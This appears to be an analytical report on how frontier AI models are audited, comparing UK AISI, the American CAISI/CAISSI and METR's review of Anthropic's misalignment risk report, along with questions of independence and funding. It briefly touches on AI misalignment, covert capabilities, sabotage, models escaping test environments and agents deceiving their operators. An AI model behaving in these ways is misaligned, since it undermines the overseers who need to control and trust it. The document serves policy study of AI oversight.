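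The institute's main complaint was that UK AISI lacked legal power. It argued that testing is meaningful only if the law lets regulators keep unsafe products off the market, and that UK AISI should also be able to compel access to models, training data and documents. It compared the voluntary system to one in which drug manufacturers alone set the standards for testing their drugs and no regulator could refuse approval. In 2026 UK AISI still had no regulatory power.

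Like UK AISI, auditors in other fields often cannot block a product. A financial auditor can decline to endorse a company's accounts but cannot stop the company trading. Product-testing organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories certify goods for companies that choose to pay, which works if customers avoid uncertified goods. In finance, public authorities set and enforce the rules for auditors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for AI. Because auditing and enforcement can be separate, UK AISI's lack of power over releases does not disqualify its testing as an audit, though it leaves companies free to ignore the findings.

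The power to compel access is more closely tied to auditing, because it affects what evidence the auditor sees. International and American financial auditing standards set out what auditors should do when a company withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. A tester that relies on voluntary access may never get to write a report. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the refusal as the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The public learned of it from the press, since the institute had no test report in which to record it.

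### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

A review that METR published on 20 October 2026 looks more like an audit, because it started from a claim Anthropic had made about its own safety. The company had argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment, or failure to act as intended, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. A reviewer can dispute each claim and check whether the conclusion still holds.

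Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody could have found by testing the model or reading the public report.

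The review was also quite thin. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In a sense, METR and the institutes each did half of an audit. METR judged a company's safety claim but gathered little evidence of its own, while the institutes in 2024 gathered plenty of evidence without using it to test a safety claim.

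METR's other reviews of Anthropic show what checking a company's records can add. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey about the use of its models. METR agreed that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it also judged the models against a standard, Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and thought they might plausibly have crossed it.

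By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". This deeper access did not let the public see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take more of METR's findings on trust, as they do with any auditor who works with confidential records.

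The table compares the 2024 joint tests and METR's October review with an AAL-2 audit as Brundage and colleagues describe it.

| | Joint tests, 2024 | Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Proposed AAL-2 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Pre-release models | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Key systems with removable safeguards, internal records and staff interviews, over months |
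| Scope | One model's capabilities, plus safeguards for Sonnet | Misalignment risk from Anthropic's models | One or more systems and the company's wider practices |
| Standard | None; comparison with other models and human experts | Anthropic's claim that the risk was low | The company's claims and policies, regulations and industry best practice |
| Conclusion | Scores, with no judgement on safety or release | Risk probably low, but evidence inadequate for confidence | Moderate assurance about the company's claims and practices |
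| Publication | Detailed reports after release, without UK AISI's biology findings | Public, with no redactions; Anthropic held a veto | Standardised report, with a summary or redacted version for the public |

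## Independence from the companies and from the government of the day

Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review, but an auditor is supposed to be free of that kind of influence. A government tester has to be independent both of the company whose model it tests and of the politicians it works for. UK AISI and its American counterpart are fairly independent of the companies but less independent of their own governments, and the American body's position weakened a good deal during 2026.

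### Money, access and staff

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so a company can't punish an unwelcome finding by taking its fee elsewhere. But it can withhold its next model, so an institute that wants access to that model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the British institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies.

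UK AISI shows little sign of having softened its findings, since it says it has found major gaps in every leading model. But the public does not always learn which model a finding concerns. In May 2026 The New York Times described the institute's staff getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. Withholding the name may have been right, but it also spared the chatbot's developer some embarrassment.

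The institute's staff of about 100 come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. They earn up to £145,000, apart from senior leaders, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to leave, and someone who may later want a job at OpenAI has a mild incentive not to make enemies there. But many of the people who know how to break a frontier model learned by working on one, so a tester that refused to hire them would gain independence at the expense of skill.

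Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had a more direct conflict. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale probably cost him a great deal of money. Selling the stake properly dealt with the conflict, but ties to a former or future employer are harder to deal with. The American center faced that difficulty in April 2026, when Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days.

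The British government also has its own dealings with Anthropic. In February 2025, when it renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with the company to explore how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could improve public services. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* attributes the deal to a new Sovereign AI unit rather than to UK AISI. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the deal was not exclusive and that the announcement mentioned no financial terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the prospect of government agencies using Claude and, in the same statement, promised to keep working closely with UK AISI.

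One arm of the government was therefore promoting a product while another tested it for dangers. No public evidence suggests that this influenced a test, but a private auditor whose parent company had a similar arrangement with a client would need to explain how its audit remained independent.

### What changed in Britain in February 2025

When Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute also invited grant applications on social harms. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home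 Office, and closer ties to the defence and intelligence agencies.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that ministers had removed bias from the institute's scope, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

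The critics were right that Kyle had dropped bias, which Sunak had named as part of the institute's remit. Kyle pointed to other programmes in his department that dealt with it. Some of the wider fears proved exaggerated, including Meyer's claim that the institute had stopped watching societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. Kyle warned in his statement to Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves", and the institute has since tested whether models would sabotage research. In 2025 it also published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

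A minister changed the institute's remit simply by announcing it. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The instruction was sensible, but the same power would let a minister exclude a subject or a company from testing. The institute is also close to the prime minister's office. In May 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an adviser on AI to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer.

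The renaming came in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI declaration in Paris. Meyer saw the institute's revised mission as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump. This interpretation is plausible, but the timing is the main evidence for it.

### The two American renamings

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that US AISI would become CAISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would stay inside NIST and keep making voluntary agreements with developers, but its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

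A strict reading of "demonstrable" could exclude risks that nobody has yet shown in practice, such as a model escaping human control, where early testing might be most useful. But the word can also be read to mean only that testers should prefer evidence to speculation, and "such as" leaves the list open.

The rest of the mandate raises a more serious problem for independence. CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. It was also told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. An accountant who checked a company's books and also lobbied foreign governments on its behalf would not be considered independent. CAISI kept testing, contrary to some expectations, but a company that dislikes its findings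 can now object that CAISI is also supposed to defend the industry's interests.

The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal departments to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it left legal definitions unchanged for the time being, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. By 12 October, CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The important change in 2026 was to the center's leadership.

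### Who runs CAISSI

In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. This comes from a report in The Information, which Reuters relayed on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Cairncross's office had also made the September request to hold new models back from UK AISI.

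On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former government officials, center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, but their account fits the earlier one. The story, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was acting director. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

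The same story says that the center had stopped publishing its research. Complaints had begun in the summer. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter along with his argument that publishing more research would make American developers more competitive. He wrote to two White House officials rather than to the commerce secretary, which suggests he thought the White House was in charge.

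The center still published some work. It released the assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, a month after Budd's letter. On 24 November it released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra capability a model gives its users, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. But guidance on how to test doesn't replace test results. If the center tests American models and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing alarming or someone chose to withhold the findings.

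Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might be politicising decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the reported order to stop publishing, if given, would be a clear case of muting the center's findings.

Others argue that the move could bring a small office with no permanent director more prominence, and perhaps funding, because it would work closer to the president. Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that it was hard to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

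Britain's experience gives this view some weight. UK AISI has worked closely with the centre of government and has become better funded and more prominent than CAISI. It has also kept publishing results on the most capable American models, which makes it much easier for outsiders to notice if politics starts to affect its work. CAISI has also become close to the centre of government, but so far without comparable funding, and it has published less.

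### When the model is Chinese

CAISI's political independence is under particular strain when it evaluates DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI is mandated to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and also to promote American technology. A bad result for DeepSeek would therefore suit both the government that ordered the test and DeepSeek's American competitors. At a House hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, a member of Congress praised CAISI for its "strong report" of autumn 2025 on DeepSeek's implications for national security.

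A tester's interest in a result does not make the result wrong, but readers should consider how easily others could check it. Results for the Chinese models are easier to check. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model was open-weight, as NIST noted, so anyone could download it. CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek, and a sceptical researcher in any country could run similar tests. The American government has less reason to want a bad result for an unreleased American model, but the company controls access to it and almost nobody else can repeat the test.

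A second government can also provide a partial check. UK AISI worked with CAISI on Kimi K3, and they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Britain is a close American ally, so it is not a neutral party, but it has less at stake in the commercial competition.

Political pressure may not always favour harsher findings about China. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). In his letter, Khanna (2026) argued that CAISI needed to keep studying how these models manipulate their answers because they might be only three to six months behind the leading American ones. An administration that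 only wanted to embarrass China would presumably have kept publishing those results. The reason for the change is unclear, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust CAISI's choice of what to report.

### Who should do the auditing

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times in 2026. "That is the job of democratic institutions." His view is strong because voters can remove a government but not an AI company's chief executive. Governments also have secret knowledge that private testers lack. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private tester might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators. The point about expertise is a good one, though UK AISI's work on sabotage suggests that government testers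 can also study how agents misbehave.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditing, which would give politicians less influence over the findings but bring back the commercial pressure that public funding removes. They propose requiring auditors to disclose their ties to companies, imposing cooling-off periods to slow the movement of staff between auditors and companies, and paying auditors by means other than a fee from the company they audit. For example, a public body could pay auditors from a levy on the whole industry.

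The White House has chosen private auditors, so far without much of that protection. On 29 September 2026 companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House task force coordinates the government's dealings with AI firms and others, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, October 2026).

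If each company hires its own auditor, it can presumably choose a sympathetic one and replace one that causes trouble. Financial auditors are also tempted to please the companies that hire them, but they have thousands of potential clients, while an AI auditor working under the accord would have only six and would be hurt more by losing one. The companies may also sign the first contracts before anyone knows the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

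Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for something firmer. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they called for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell proposed a similar structure on 7 October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would write the standards, government and private testers would test models continuously, and independent audits would confirm that companies complied. Her framework separates testing from auditing but does not yet specify who would pay the auditors or how the rules would be enforced.

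Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, followed this with a joint letter to the White House. They wanted federal agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models escaping their test environments, as *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 14 October. They also asked the administration to give CAISSI enough money and expertise to keep up, and to complement federal testing with qualified private testers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The senators wanted federal bodies to be able to test models "independently", which here seems to mean without relying on the companies. Kratsios was one of the letter's two recipients, and his growing role at CAISSI is the main reason to doubt its independence from the government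 of the day.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei runs Anthropic, which the law would cover, and that is a reason to read the details carefully, but mandatory testing would also take away Anthropic's current freedom to refuse testing.

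Amodei's plan would largely solve the problem of access, but it would make political independence much more important. At present, a White House that pressures its testers can affect what the public learns about a model. If the testers' findings could stop a company's training, the White House could also use that pressure to favour one company over another.
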